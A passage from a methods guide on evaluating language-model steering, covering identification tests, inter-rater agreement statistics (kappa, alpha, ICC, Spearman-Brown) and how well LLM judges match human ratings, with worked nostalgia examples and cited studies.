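Readers can also be given a description and asked to pick the text that matches it. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment* (2025), people saw the name of an emotion and picked the sentence that fitted it best. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave an LLM judge the description of a feature and three sets of 12 steered texts. One set came from steering with that feature and the others from steering with two random features.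 When the descriptions were based on texts that activate the feature, the judge picked the right set 49.6% of the time for one group of Llama 3.1 features and 34.0% for one group of GPT-2 features. The second result is practically the same as guessing. Either the descriptions were wrong or steering with those features had no recognisable effect, but the test doesn't show which.

After correction for guessing, the results look like this:

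| Test | Correct by guessing | Correct | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method B, six moods (invented) | 17% | 45% | 0.34 |
| Dokme and colleagues, seven options | 14% | 86.9% | 0.85 |
| *PersonaManifold*, two options | 50% | 86.1% | 0.72 |
| Paulo and Belrose, five passages | 20% | 65% | 0.56 |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Llama 3.1, three sets | 33% | 49.6% | 0.24 |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues, GPT-2, three sets | 33% | 34.0% | 0.01 |

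The correction accounts for how many options there were, but not for how similar they were.

### Choosing the wrong options

Readers can easily tell nostalgia from irritation. If the other choices were homesickness, grief and tenderness, far fewer than 27 readers might choose nostalgia, even though method B's answers would be the same. Paulo and Belrose found a strong effect like this when they replaced the usual intruder with a passage that activated the same feature more or less strongly than the other passages did. On this harder test, a language model found the intruder 51% of the time at best, and for many combinations of strengths it did no better than guessing.

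*PersonaManifold* selected triplets in which, by the automatic measure, the less similar character was at least three times as far from the third character as the more similar one. The 86.1% score therefore comes from easy questions. The researchers then inspected 50 triplets with disagreements and attributed 62% of them to the two characters being about equally similar to the third. This is hard to reconcile with their selection rule, unless readers' judgements of similarity sometimes differ considerably from the automatic measure.

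To compare steering methods fairly, researchers should choose one list of possible targets before seeing any outputs and use it for every method. The list should include alternatives that are close to the real target and others that are distant from it. Researchers should publish the list with the score.

A short list of options can also make a weak result look good. When Rajaram and colleagues steered a model's description of hay bales on a farm towards pizza, the model described a picnic. A reader who had to choose between hay, pizza and two unrelated objects might well pick pizza as the closest match. Adding "none of these" or more wrong answers would help. In *EmoACT* (2025), for example, a robot expressed only four emotions, but viewers chose from seven so that they wouldn't have to pick the closest of the four.

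### Giveaway words

Method A's kettle answer uses the word "nostalgic" six times, so nearly every reader would identify its target, as instructed, and A would beat B.

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found that a simple rule using one cue did about as well as an LLM judge. They studied features of a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, and had the judge find the odd one out among five stretches of protein. Over 5,640 trials, the judge was right 34.3% of the time. The rule, which used only the identities of the highlighted amino acids (the building blocks of proteins), was right 36.3% of the time. Of the 17 features that passed the judge's test, 16 also passed with the rule. The judge may have used other information, but its score gives little evidence of that.

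Steering researchers can run the same check by using a word-counting rule to identify the targets. If the rule does as well as the readers, their success isn't evidence that the outputs convey anything beyond vocabulary. Researchers can also delete the target's name and close synonyms before readers see the texts. Method A's answer would then be little more than plain instructions, and readers would probably stop calling it nostalgic. That answer should stay in the test, because dropping such outputs would hide the method's failures.

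Jedryszek and Crook recommend intruders that share the giveaway cue. For nostalgia, an intruder could mention a grandmother and an old kitchen without any affection or sense of loss. It is better to steer the intruder too, towards another mood and with an effect of similar size on the model, since readers might spot an unsteered intruder as the only fluent text among four steered ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues matched the size of the effect by adjusting the strength for each feature until steering changed the model's next-word probabilities by a set amount.

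### Recognisable but badly written

Exaggerated text is often easier to recognise than good writing. Dokme and colleagues varied a training setting that, when raised, made their model put more weight on emotion and less on fluent, faithful text. At the highest value, a sad version of a problem about chocolate bars began "A single, forgotten memories, a poignant reminder of a forgotten heart". The classifier still detected the intended emotion in 99.8% of these texts, and people gave them the highest average rating for emotional intensity, 8.1 out of 10. But only 0.2% of the texts kept all the numbers and quantities of the original problem.

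An identification test therefore still needs the rubric's questions about usefulness and readability. The researcher can then count an output as a success only if readers identify the target and the text is also useful and readable. If readers identify nostalgia in 27 of method B's 60 answers, but only 20 of those are also useful and readable, B succeeds in 20 of 60 cases.

Identification rates, like win rates against unsteered output, may fail to distinguish a strong method from a weaker one. Method D only adds "as my late mother always did" to a plain answer, but that may be enough for readers to choose nostalgia, and D would then score as high as method B. Listing alternatives closer to nostalgia might separate the two methods. Readers can also state how confident they are, as the workers in the maths study did.

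## Measuring and interpreting disagreement between raters

Suppose two readers rate method B's answer about a grandmother's kettle for nostalgia on a seven-point scale, and one gives it 6 while the other gives it 2. If one of them only skimmed the text, the researcher can discard that rating. If they mean different things by nostalgia, the problem is that the target style isn't clearly defined. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the researcher needs other evidence to find the cause.

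### Five causes of disagreement

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications on annotation (labelling or rating data) and interviews with ten researchers who do it. It found that problems that look alike in the ratings often need different remedies. These problems can come from careless raters, unclear instructions, texts with too little information, and the raters' own values and beliefs. When raters give numbers, they may also use the scale differently from one another.

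| Cause | Kettle example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague target | Raters split over a fond description of an enamel kettle still in use | Disagreement shrinks once the question says which meaning of nostalgia counts |
| Ambiguous text | "They don't make kettles like that any more" may be fond or sarcastic | Disagreement is concentrated on a few texts, and raters' explanations give different readings of the same sentence |
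| Different use of the scale | One rater gives two answers 1 and 3, another gives them 4 and 6 | Raters put the texts in the same order but have different averages or spreads |
| Inattention | A rater gives a plain answer about vinegar a 6 | The rater fails easy check texts and can't explain the score |
| Culture or taste | The kitchen with vinegar behind the flour is familiar to one rater and foreign to another | Each rater's answers are stable, and raters with similar backgrounds agree more with each other |

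Asking raters for a one-sentence reason is an easy way to collect some of this evidence. The reasons should come from the same people as the ratings. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) notes that an early dataset took its explanations from people who had not chosen the labels, while later datasets collected labels and explanations together.

Vague targets and ambiguous texts are hard to separate completely. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) describes ambiguity as an interaction between a text and the instructions that leaves even an expert not knowing what to answer. The possibly sarcastic sentence about kettles would cause less disagreement if the rubric gave a score of 1 whenever it is unclear whether a text is affectionate.

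Whether a rating counts as a mistake can also depend on the guidelines. In *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024), assessors examined disagreements over whether names referred to people, places or organisations, and attributed 41.5% of them to annotator error. Many of the labels they counted as errors would have been acceptable under another version of the guidelines.

Showing raters the same texts again after a delay measures how stable their answers are. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) suggests comparing this stability with the agreement between raters. If raters disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the texts may be ambiguous or difficult, or the raters may be careless.

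One study had 16 crowdworkers label 200 texts twice, two weeks apart, in four tasks such as spotting offensive language. Two workers gave the same label 66.7% of the time on average, and workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time. Workers therefore disagreed with each other only slightly more often than with themselves. The study used texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so workers would probably label ordinary texts more consistently.

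Two specialists then classified texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications were not significantly related to the two kinds of agreement. The specialists also agreed little with each other (Cohen's kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task). Repeated ratings can show that answers are unstable, but this small experiment does not support using them to distinguish taste from ambiguity.

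### Correcting agreement for chance

Cohen's kappa applies when two raters sort the same outputs into categories. It compares their observed agreement, $P_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Suppose two raters say whether each of 100 outputs is nostalgic. Both say yes to 45 and both say no to 25. They disagree on the other 30, and each rater says yes to 15 of those. They agree on 70 outputs, so the observed agreement $P_o$ is 0.70.

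Each rater says yes to 60 outputs and no to 40. If they gave these answers at random, both would say yes to 36% of outputs (0.6 × 0.6) and both would say no to 16% (0.4 × 0.4). $P_e$ is therefore 0.52, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.375$$

The raters achieved 37.5% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. With only 100 outputs, the approximate 95% confidence interval is 19% to 56%. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) recommends reporting such an interval and warns that labels like "moderate" or "substantial" agreement have no universally accepted thresholds.

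Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most outputs if steering works so well that nearly every output shows the target. The table compares the first example with two others and adds Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement falls when one answer dominates.

| Both say yes | Both say no | Split evenly | Agreement | Expected by chance (kappa) | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 25 | 30 | 70% | 52.0% | 0.375 | 0.42 |
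| 68 | 2 | 30 | 70% | 71.8% | −0.06 | 0.58 |
| 88 | 2 | 10 | 90% | 87.0% | 0.23 | 0.89 |

The raters agree on more outputs in the last row than in the first (90 instead of 70), but kappa is lower. Real ratings can also have high agreement and low kappa. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two sets of scores for the form of summaries matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was zero for some sets of items because one annotator gave every item the same answer.

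Statisticians disagree about whether this is a flaw. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa calculates chance agreement as if every rating were a random guess. Kraemer and colleagues respond that high reliability is hard to reach on any measure when the items are very similar. Both arguments apply to steered outputs. A high AC1 shows that the raters usually gave the same answer, while a low kappa is a sign that the outputs did little to test whether the raters could tell nostalgic text from plain text.

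Adding unsteered outputs provides those chances but can make the raters seem to agree more than they do on steered outputs. If both raters also say no to 100 unsteered outputs, kappa in the last example rises from 0.23 to 0.90, although they judge the steered outputs as before. Researchers should therefore calculate agreement within each method's outputs as well as across all outputs, and publish the counts of yes and no answers.

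### More raters and finer scales

Krippendorff's alpha works with two or more raters, even if some haven't rated every output. It compares observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha lets the researcher choose how much each disagreement counts. For categories, any two different answers count as a disagreement of 1. For numerical scores, researchers commonly use the squared difference, so a 0 against a 2 counts four times as much as a 0 against a 1. Alpha therefore suits the three-point kettle rubric. James calls alpha equivalent to kappa for two raters and unordered categories, but the two calculate chance agreement differently. In the first example, alpha is 0.378 and kappa is 0.375, and the gap can grow when one rater says yes much more often than the other.

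The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits sliders and other scales that researchers treat as continuous. It measures how much of the variation in the ratings comes from differences between the texts:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variation caused by some raters being more generous than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the remaining variation. This version measures absolute agreement. The consistency version leaves out $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$, so it ignores differences in generosity.

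Suppose one rater gives five texts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 for consistency but 0.56 for absolute agreement. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, because a higher value for consistency indicates a systematic difference between raters.

The choice between consistency and absolute agreement depends on who rated what. If every rater judges outputs from all the methods, consistency is enough, since differences in generosity cancel out. If different people rate different methods, the researcher needs absolute agreement. When each text has its own random set of raters, only a simpler one-way ICC is available, and it can't separate generosity from error.

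### Averaging over many raters

A low single-rater ICC doesn't rule out a reliable average. If $r$ is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

The average becomes more reliable because random errors partly cancel, while the differences between texts remain. In the emotion-steering study, a single rater's reliability for sadness was 0.24. Solving the formula for $k$ gives the number of raters needed for a reliability of 0.8:

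$$k = \frac{R_k\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R_k)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.76}{0.24 \times 0.2} \approx 12.7$$

About 13 raters are therefore needed. This may be slightly too low, because the formula predicts a reliability of 0.76 for ten raters, while Diallo and colleagues report 0.71. Starting from 0.71 instead gives about 17 raters. Their figures are averages over 19 prompts, and reliability varied from prompt to prompt.

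Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula by twice repeating an older study in which people rated the similarity of 353 word pairs. Each repetition collected 13 ratings per pair. Individual ratings had a reliability of 0.574, but the averages of 13 ratings from the two repetitions agreed at 0.940. The formula predicted this rise closely from only two ratings per pair. They recommend reporting both figures, since the lower one describes the rating process and the higher one the averages that people will use.

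Averages can rank steering methods correctly even when individual readers often put them in the wrong order. One reader may give method B's answer a low score because of a bad mood, and another may give method D's a high score because it mentions a mother. With enough readers and instructions, these errors largely cancel, and a consistent advantage for B becomes visible. But if a reader dislikes every answer in B's style, only other readers' scores can offset that dislike, because it lowers that reader's score for B on every instruction.

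### When readers fall into two camps

Suppose a new method, E, writes cheerfully about an enamel kettle that still whistles every morning. Of 100 readers, 60 take nostalgia to mean longing and 40 take it to mean fondness. Their average ratings are:

| Readers | Method B | Method E |
|---|---|---|
| 60 who expect longing | 6 | 2 |
| 40 who expect fondness | 2 | 6 |
| All 100 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

Method B wins by 0.8 points on average, although every reader scores the two methods four points apart, some favoring B and others favoring E. Recruiting more readers from the same population would make the average more precise without making it more informative. In a population with 40 readers who expect longing and 60 who expect fondness, method E would win by the same margin.

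The Spearman–Brown formula gives no warning of this. Suppose a share $p$ of readers belongs to one camp, the two camps put all texts in exactly opposite order, and nobody makes random errors. Two readers then have a correlation of 1 if they belong to the same camp and −1 if they don't. Over all possible pairs, the average correlation is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 - 2p(1-p) = (2p-1)^2$$

If three quarters of careful readers have one idea of the target and the rest have the opposite idea, the single-rater reliability is 0.25, almost the same as for sadness. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 12 of these readers are enough for a reliability of 0.8. A single-rater reliability of about 0.25 can therefore come from careless readers who share one idea of the target or from careful readers with two opposite ideas.

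The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies it to language models acting as raters and treats the result as an upper bound, because differences between kinds of rater don't average out. With human readers, a researcher can check for opposing camps by correlating each pair of readers' scores over many texts. Most pairs will have weak positive correlations if the readers share a view but their scores are noisy. If the readers are split into opposing camps, the correlations will be strongly positive within a camp and strongly negative between camps.

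### Error or information?

Annotation researchers have long disagreed about whether to average out raters' disagreements. The traditional view is that each text has one correct label and that raters' answers differ from it by varying amounts. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each rater's error rates, which lets researchers give less weight to unreliable raters. In 2008, Snow and colleagues strengthened the case for averaging by finding that averages of non-experts' ratings matched experts' judgements better than individual ratings did.

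Wong and Paritosh defend averaging on more practical grounds, arguing that if people use only the average, its reliability is what matters. They hope this approach will make it easier to build reliable datasets for subjective qualities such as emotions, where individuals rarely agree closely. Their best evidence is the increase in reliability from 0.574 to 0.940.

Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the material. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, gave this variation its current name and argued for keeping it when researchers collect data, train models and evaluate them. Some of the strongest evidence comes from Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who, according to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), asked people whether one sentence follows from another and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings and that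 noise alone couldn't explain it.

People also seem fairly sure of their answers when they disagree. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let annotators choose several labels in the same kind of task, but 83% of responses contained only one. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that annotators differ in how often they use each label, which suggests that some disagreement comes from the person and not the text. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a study of two datasets in which people judged AI responses. Raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements came from error alone.

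These results don't show that either side is right in general. An average can be reliable even when raters split into two opposite camps, as the calculation above shows, so a reliable average isn't evidence of a single correct answer. Disagreement that persists with more ratings isn't evidence of settled opinions either, since Abercrombie and colleagues found that people changed about a quarter of their own answers within two weeks. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not classify variation as signal or noise in advance. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical model with separate terms for each annotator's own idea of the correct answer, the difficulty of the item, and noise. This model seems the most sensible approach for steering, although estimating all three terms requires several ratings per text and, ideally, repeat ratings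 from the same annotators.

An evaluator who averages the ratings would report that method B is more nostalgic than method E, with 4.4 points against 3.6. If the two camps rank all the texts in opposite orders, the evaluator would also report a reliability of 0.04 for one reader and 0.81 for the average of 100. An evaluator who keeps the variation would report that 60% of readers found B more nostalgic and 40% found E more nostalgic, both groups by four points, and would publish the individual ratings. Both reports are accurate, but a developer would need the second to see that choosing B would disappoint 40% of readers.

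### What to do when agreement is low

Before changing the question, researchers should check whether the outputs differ enough for raters to agree about them. The ICC depends on differences between texts, so it will be close to zero if steering has no effect, however good the raters are. This may be why agreement was low for surprise in the emotion-steering study, where the average rating hardly moved. Researchers can include reference texts by human writers, some with a lot of the target quality and some with none. If raters agree about these texts but not about the steered ones, the question is probably fine and the method has failed to produce a recognisable effect.

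If raters disagree about the reference texts too, and their explanations contain different definitions, the researcher should rewrite the question and have new raters judge the outputs from all the methods again. A rewrite can raise agreement but make the judgements miss something relevant. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher whose team was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. The team agreed more when they marked longer passages, but a claim that a lawyer repeated three times then counted only once, even though repetition makes a claim more persuasive.

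Adding raters helps when the question is clear, raters' scores correlate weakly but positively, and their errors show no pattern. It doesn't help when the question is vague or raters are split into opposing camps. Removing raters who disagree with the majority can be worse than adding more. Harvey and colleagues describe a 2025 study of annotation managers who treated all low-agreement work as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although unclear tasks or material were a more likely cause of widespread disagreement.

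If raters give stable answers but fall into groups, the researcher should report each group's results separately. The groups may reflect raters' backgrounds. James cites research that found that people from different countries differ greatly in which English posts they label as hate speech. For nostalgia, the researcher could instead ask raters beforehand whether the word means longing or fondness to them. The researcher should define the groups before looking at the ratings, because groups based on the ratings will differ even if the ratings are random. If agreement isn't clearly higher within the groups than across all raters, the groups don't explain the disagreement.

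Comparing groups of raters also requires enough raters in each group. In the emotion-steering study, 62% of participants (about 118 people) identified with Western or European culture and 28% (about 53) with African culture. A typical prompt had ten raters, of whom only about three would be in the smaller group. The study could therefore compare the groups' averages over all prompts but not their judgements of individual texts.

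It sometimes makes sense to drop a target from the comparison if raters still disagree about the reference texts after a rewrite and no grouping explains why. The researcher should set the rule for dropping targets in advance and name the dropped ones in the results. Otherwise, it will be tempting to drop targets on which a favoured method loses.

Ambiguous outputs should stay in a comparison of steering methods. Harvey and colleagues suggest filtering out material with too little information, which is reasonable for building a clean dataset, but here the steering method may have caused the ambiguity. If method D produces 20 answers that are only vaguely nostalgic and the researcher removes them because raters disagree, D's average will come from its clearest successes and plainest failures, and will no longer describe what the method usually produces.

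## Using language models as raters

Steering studies often replace human raters with an LLM judge, because it can apply a rubric to tens of thousands of outputs for a few dollars. The judge may score something other than the intended content or style, so people need to check a sample of its scores.

### How a judge produces a score

For each output and question, the researcher sends the judge a prompt containing the question, the scale, the text to rate and the format for the answer. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompts for SteerScope, a set of tests for steering methods that reuses AxBench's three questions. The concept prompt names the target, marks where the output begins and ends, and asks for a short explanation followed by a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The rating has a fixed format so that a script can extract it.

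The explanation comes before the score because a language model writes one word at a time, each based on the words before it. An explanation can therefore only affect a score that comes after it. Wu and colleagues found that explanations improved AxBench's scores, but they don't always help. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) tested a judge on replies in conversations that five people had also labelled. Where all five agreed, the judge's agreement with them on a graded scale was 0.63 without an explanation and 0.56 with one. For yes-or-no labels, it was 0.93 without an explanation and 0.92 with one. Researchers should therefore test the prompt with and without an explanation on their own targets.

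They also have to choose the judge's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words. SteerScope sets it to 0, so the judge always picks the most likely word and gives nearly the same score each time. Another option is to combine several verdicts. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) has the judge compare each pair of answers three times, draws a new order for the two answers each time, and takes the majority verdict. This reduces random variation between calls, but doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time, such as giving credit for the word "nostalgic".

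### Why steering studies use judges

Human raters could not make all the judgements needed. Yang, Jiang and colleagues needed 15,000 judgements to test one method at one steering strength, because they asked three questions about each of ten outputs for 500 concepts. Many of their methods had 14 strengths to test, so each of those methods required 210,000 judgements. Pan and colleagues collected more than 180,000 language-model judgements for under $20. In the emotion-steering study, by contrast, 190 people spent about an hour each rating versions of a single answer.

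A judge also makes an evaluation easier to repeat, since other researchers can run the same prompt on new outputs. But the company that provides the judge may later change the model, so Pan and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with a small Llama model on their own computer. They recorded which of three answers (first text, second text or tie) the model gave the highest probability, rather than having it write a verdict.

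### How well judges match people

Several steering studies had people rate some of the outputs that the language model judge rated. The largest of these checks is in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* by Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026). The six researchers split 1,200 outputs among themselves and scored them using the judge's instructions, without knowing which method had produced each one.

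Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered models towards particular reasoning strategies, such as going back to correct a mistake. Three people then judged whether the steered reasoning showed the intended strategy more clearly than the unsteered reasoning. Smaller checks appear in *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026), which tests one steering method on many concepts, and in *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026), which steers diffusion models, language models that refine all the words of a text in parallel. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) checked formality scores in four languages. The figures for AxBench come from SteerScope's appendix.

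| Study | What people judged | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench, reported by Yang, Jiang and colleagues | 30 outputs for each of five people | Correlation 0.58 (0.57 between people) |
| Jafari and colleagues | 50 outputs, one person | Intraclass correlation about 0.70 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 100 outputs, two people | Same label for 89% on formality and 73% on fluency |
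| *A Universal Vibe?* | 30 outputs per language | Correlation 0.80 in German, 0.77 in English, 0.47 in Hebrew, 0.37 in Russian |
| Fang and colleagues | 200 pairs, three people | Same verdict for 82% |
| Pan and colleagues | 240 comparisons | Kappa 0.51 |
| Macocco and colleagues | 1,200 outputs, six people | Weighted kappa 0.78 for concept, 0.62 for fluency, 0.46 for instruction |

The weighted kappa in the last row counts a two-point disagreement twice as heavily as a one-point disagreement. Zeng and colleagues' kappa of 0.62 on 320 pairs of outputs falls in the same range. The table omits the emotion study's correlation of 0.776 because that figure compares averages, not scores for individual outputs.

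Some of these checks are too small to provide strong evidence. If AxBench's five raters all scored the same 30 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.58 runs from about 0.28 to 0.78. The outputs came from six methods, so there may have been only about five per method, too few to show whether the judge is equally accurate for prompted and vector-steered text. Any such difference could affect the ranking in AxBench, because Wu and colleagues relied on the judge's scores when they found that prompting steered best, followed by finetuning.

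The same calculation gives an interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.82 for Jafari and colleagues. With one annotator, there is also no way to tell whether a second person would have agreed. For Russian, the interval is about 0.01 to 0.64. *A Universal Vibe?* places the judge within the range of agreement between people, but in Hebrew the correlation was 0.615 between two people's scores and 0.474 for the judge.

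A judge can also have high overall agreement with annotators and still fail on some kinds of output. In Zhou and colleagues' check, the judge and the annotators agreed on 99% of the formal outputs but only 55% of the informal ones, which is hardly better than guessing between two labels. These figures fit the overall 89% if about 78 of the 100 outputs were formal. The low agreement on informal outputs matters because the study steered two of its four models towards informality. Agreement was also 55% on outputs of middling fluency, which are common when steering has slightly damaged a text.

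Fang and colleagues' figure of 82% agreement is more solid but isn't corrected for chance. If the judge and the annotators each said steering had worked in 80% of pairs, they would agree on 68% of pairs by chance, and kappa would be only 0.44.

Of the 1,200 outputs Macocco and colleagues examined, 176 received a 2 from the judge for following the instruction but a 1 from the human rater. Many of these were responses to short instructions such as "Explain a belief", where the model had defined the word "belief". The judge treated the definition as a direct answer, while the researchers considered it a poor one. They report that, after accounting for this mismatch, agreement on instruction following is close to agreement on the other questions.

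### Two judges and 7,200 comparisons

Judges can disagree about many individual outputs and still pick the same winner. Pan and colleagues steered answers to climate questions towards one of four values: scientific accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or concern for future generations. For each answer, a judge decided whether the steered or the unsteered version put more emphasis on the intended value, and then made the same decision for each of the other three values. The researchers calculated a net steering effect:

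$$\text{NSE} = T - S$$

$T$ is the steered answers' win rate on the intended value, and $S$ is their average win rate on the other three. Ties count as half a win. A method that makes answers more opinionated about everything raises $T$ and $S$ equally, so it scores zero.

The study covered nine methods. Eight used one of four ways of finding steering vectors, with or without a correction for the overlap between the vectors for different values. The ninth used a different layer for each value. DeepSeek's chat model and GPT-4o judged the same 7,200 comparisons, 800 for each method. They agreed on the verdict (steered, unsteered or tie) in 59.2% of comparisons (kappa 0.393). Even so, the two models' scores for the main method, shown in the first row, were almost identical.

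| Source of the vector | DeepSeek, uncorrected | DeepSeek, corrected | GPT-4o, uncorrected | GPT-4o, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference between many texts | 4.00% | 15.25% | 3.75% | 15.42% |
| Difference between two texts | −1.67% | 4.00% | 3.67% | 5.83% |
| Main pattern in the differences | 5.33% | 6.75% | 5.42% | 7.92% |
| Classifier that detects the value | 1.50% | 3.83% | 8.08% | 5.58% |

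The correction improved the first three kinds of vector under both judges. But the classifier's vectors improved only under DeepSeek and got worse under GPT-4o.

The first row can match so closely because random mistakes largely cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, as they do in averages of human ratings. Suppose the steered answer really shows more of the target in a share $p$ of comparisons, and the judge picks the wrong answer at random in a share $e$. Leaving ties aside, the judge reports a win rate of

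$$r = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Two judges that are each wrong in 16% of comparisons, and whose mistakes are independent, would agree on about 73% of them ($0.84^2 + 0.16^2$). This is also how often DeepSeek and GPT-4o agreed when neither declared a tie. If two methods have true win rates of 70% and 50%, either judge's ratings would give them about 64% and 50%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 14, but the order stays the same.

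This works only if the gap between the methods is large enough and the judge's mistakes don't depend on the method. The two judges' rankings differ considerably below the winner. The uncorrected classifier vectors come eighth of nine under DeepSeek and second under GPT-4o. The rank correlation between the judges, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.51 for all nine methods and 0.30 without the winner. The study therefore gives good evidence of which method these judges put first, but little evidence of the order of the rest.

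Disagreement between judges also matters more when researchers use the scores to choose a setting for each target, because each choice then depends on fewer outputs. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), three judges agreed on the best layer and steering strength for only 9 of 20 concepts, and for four concepts all three chose different settings. Some of the top settings may have been nearly tied, in which case the choice would make little difference to the text.

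### Rewording the judge's question

Pan and colleagues also tested how much the wording of the question affects the verdicts. They had DeepSeek judge each of 50 pairs of answers under three wordings. In each pair, one answer was steered with the corrected average-difference vectors and the other with the uncorrected ones.

| What the question asked | Pairs in which the corrected method won |
|---|---|
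| Which answer places more emphasis on the value | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Which answer expresses the value more strongly | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Which answer prioritises the value more | 33 of 50 (66%) |

The corrected method loses under the first wording and wins clearly under the third. These percentages don't show which method is better, because the researchers had chosen the pairs so that earlier results favoured each method equally often. The question also covers only the intended value, while the correction helps mainly by reducing unwanted emphasis on other values.

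The verdicts matched for 46% to 60% of the pairs, depending on which two wordings were compared. Pan and colleagues describe this as the same range as the 59.2% agreement between DeepSeek and GPT-4o. But the 59.2% includes ties, and the wording test had none, so guessing would produce a match about half the time. The two judges' 73% agreement without ties is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that the wording affected verdicts more than the choice of judge did. The pairs in the wording test were probably harder to judge, though, because both answers were steered towards the same value.

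A language model comparing texts for nostalgia could pick different winners when asked "Which text is more nostalgic?" and "Which text expresses more longing for the past?" Researchers can write two or three reasonable versions of the question before the comparison and report the result for each. If the winner changes, they need to define the target more precisely before they rank the methods.

### Order, length and shared models

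Showing the two texts in random order spreads any preference for the first or second text evenly over the methods, as it does with human raters. A stricter procedure is to ask the model about every pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie, which takes twice as many queries.

The prompt in Fang and colleagues' study always shows the unsteered text first, labels the two texts "Before Intervention" and "After Intervention", and states that the intervention succeeds if the second text shows more of the intended strategy. The judge could therefore favour the steered text because of its label, and any preference for whichever text comes second would also count as successful steering. This could raise the success rates of all the methods, but it is less of a problem when comparing them, since every method has the same advantage.

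Longer texts may also get higher scores, which is sometimes justified because they have more room to express the target. Pan and colleagues found correlations below 0.28 between the length of an answer and any of its scores, so length accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Length could still explain a small difference between two methods if one produces longer answers. Researchers can check this by comparing the methods only on pairs of outputs of similar length. They can also limit the length of all outputs, as Macocco and colleagues did at 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

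Another bias can arise when a study uses one model for several tasks, which Jafari and colleagues note is common. If a model writes the nostalgic examples for finetuning and then judges the results, the finetuned model may score well because it has learned the features that the judge rates as nostalgic. A comparison with prompting, which doesn't use those examples, would then favour finetuning. Yang, Jiang and colleagues avoid this particular overlap by using DeepSeek-V3.2 for the training examples and GPT-4o-mini for the scores.

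Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o to choose the features for their method and again as one of three judges in the final test. They then repeated the test without GPT-4o and counted a success only when both remaining judges agreed.

| Test questions | Judges | Fang and colleagues' method | Ordinary steering vectors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | All three | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
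| Competition mathematics | Without GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Science | All three | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Science | Without GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

Success rates fell under the stricter rule, but the difference between the methods hardly changed, so GPT-4o's double role explains little of the new method's lead.

Judges can also fail to give a score. When Macocco and colleagues steered models away from toxic language, their judge's safety training often kept it from rating how well a text followed the instruction. If this happens mostly with the worst texts, the average of the remaining scores makes the method look better than it is. Researchers should report the number of missing scores for each method.

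### Consistency and agreement with people

A judge is consistent if it gives the same text the same score every time. Consistency is easy to achieve but, like agreement between human raters, it doesn't make the scores valid.

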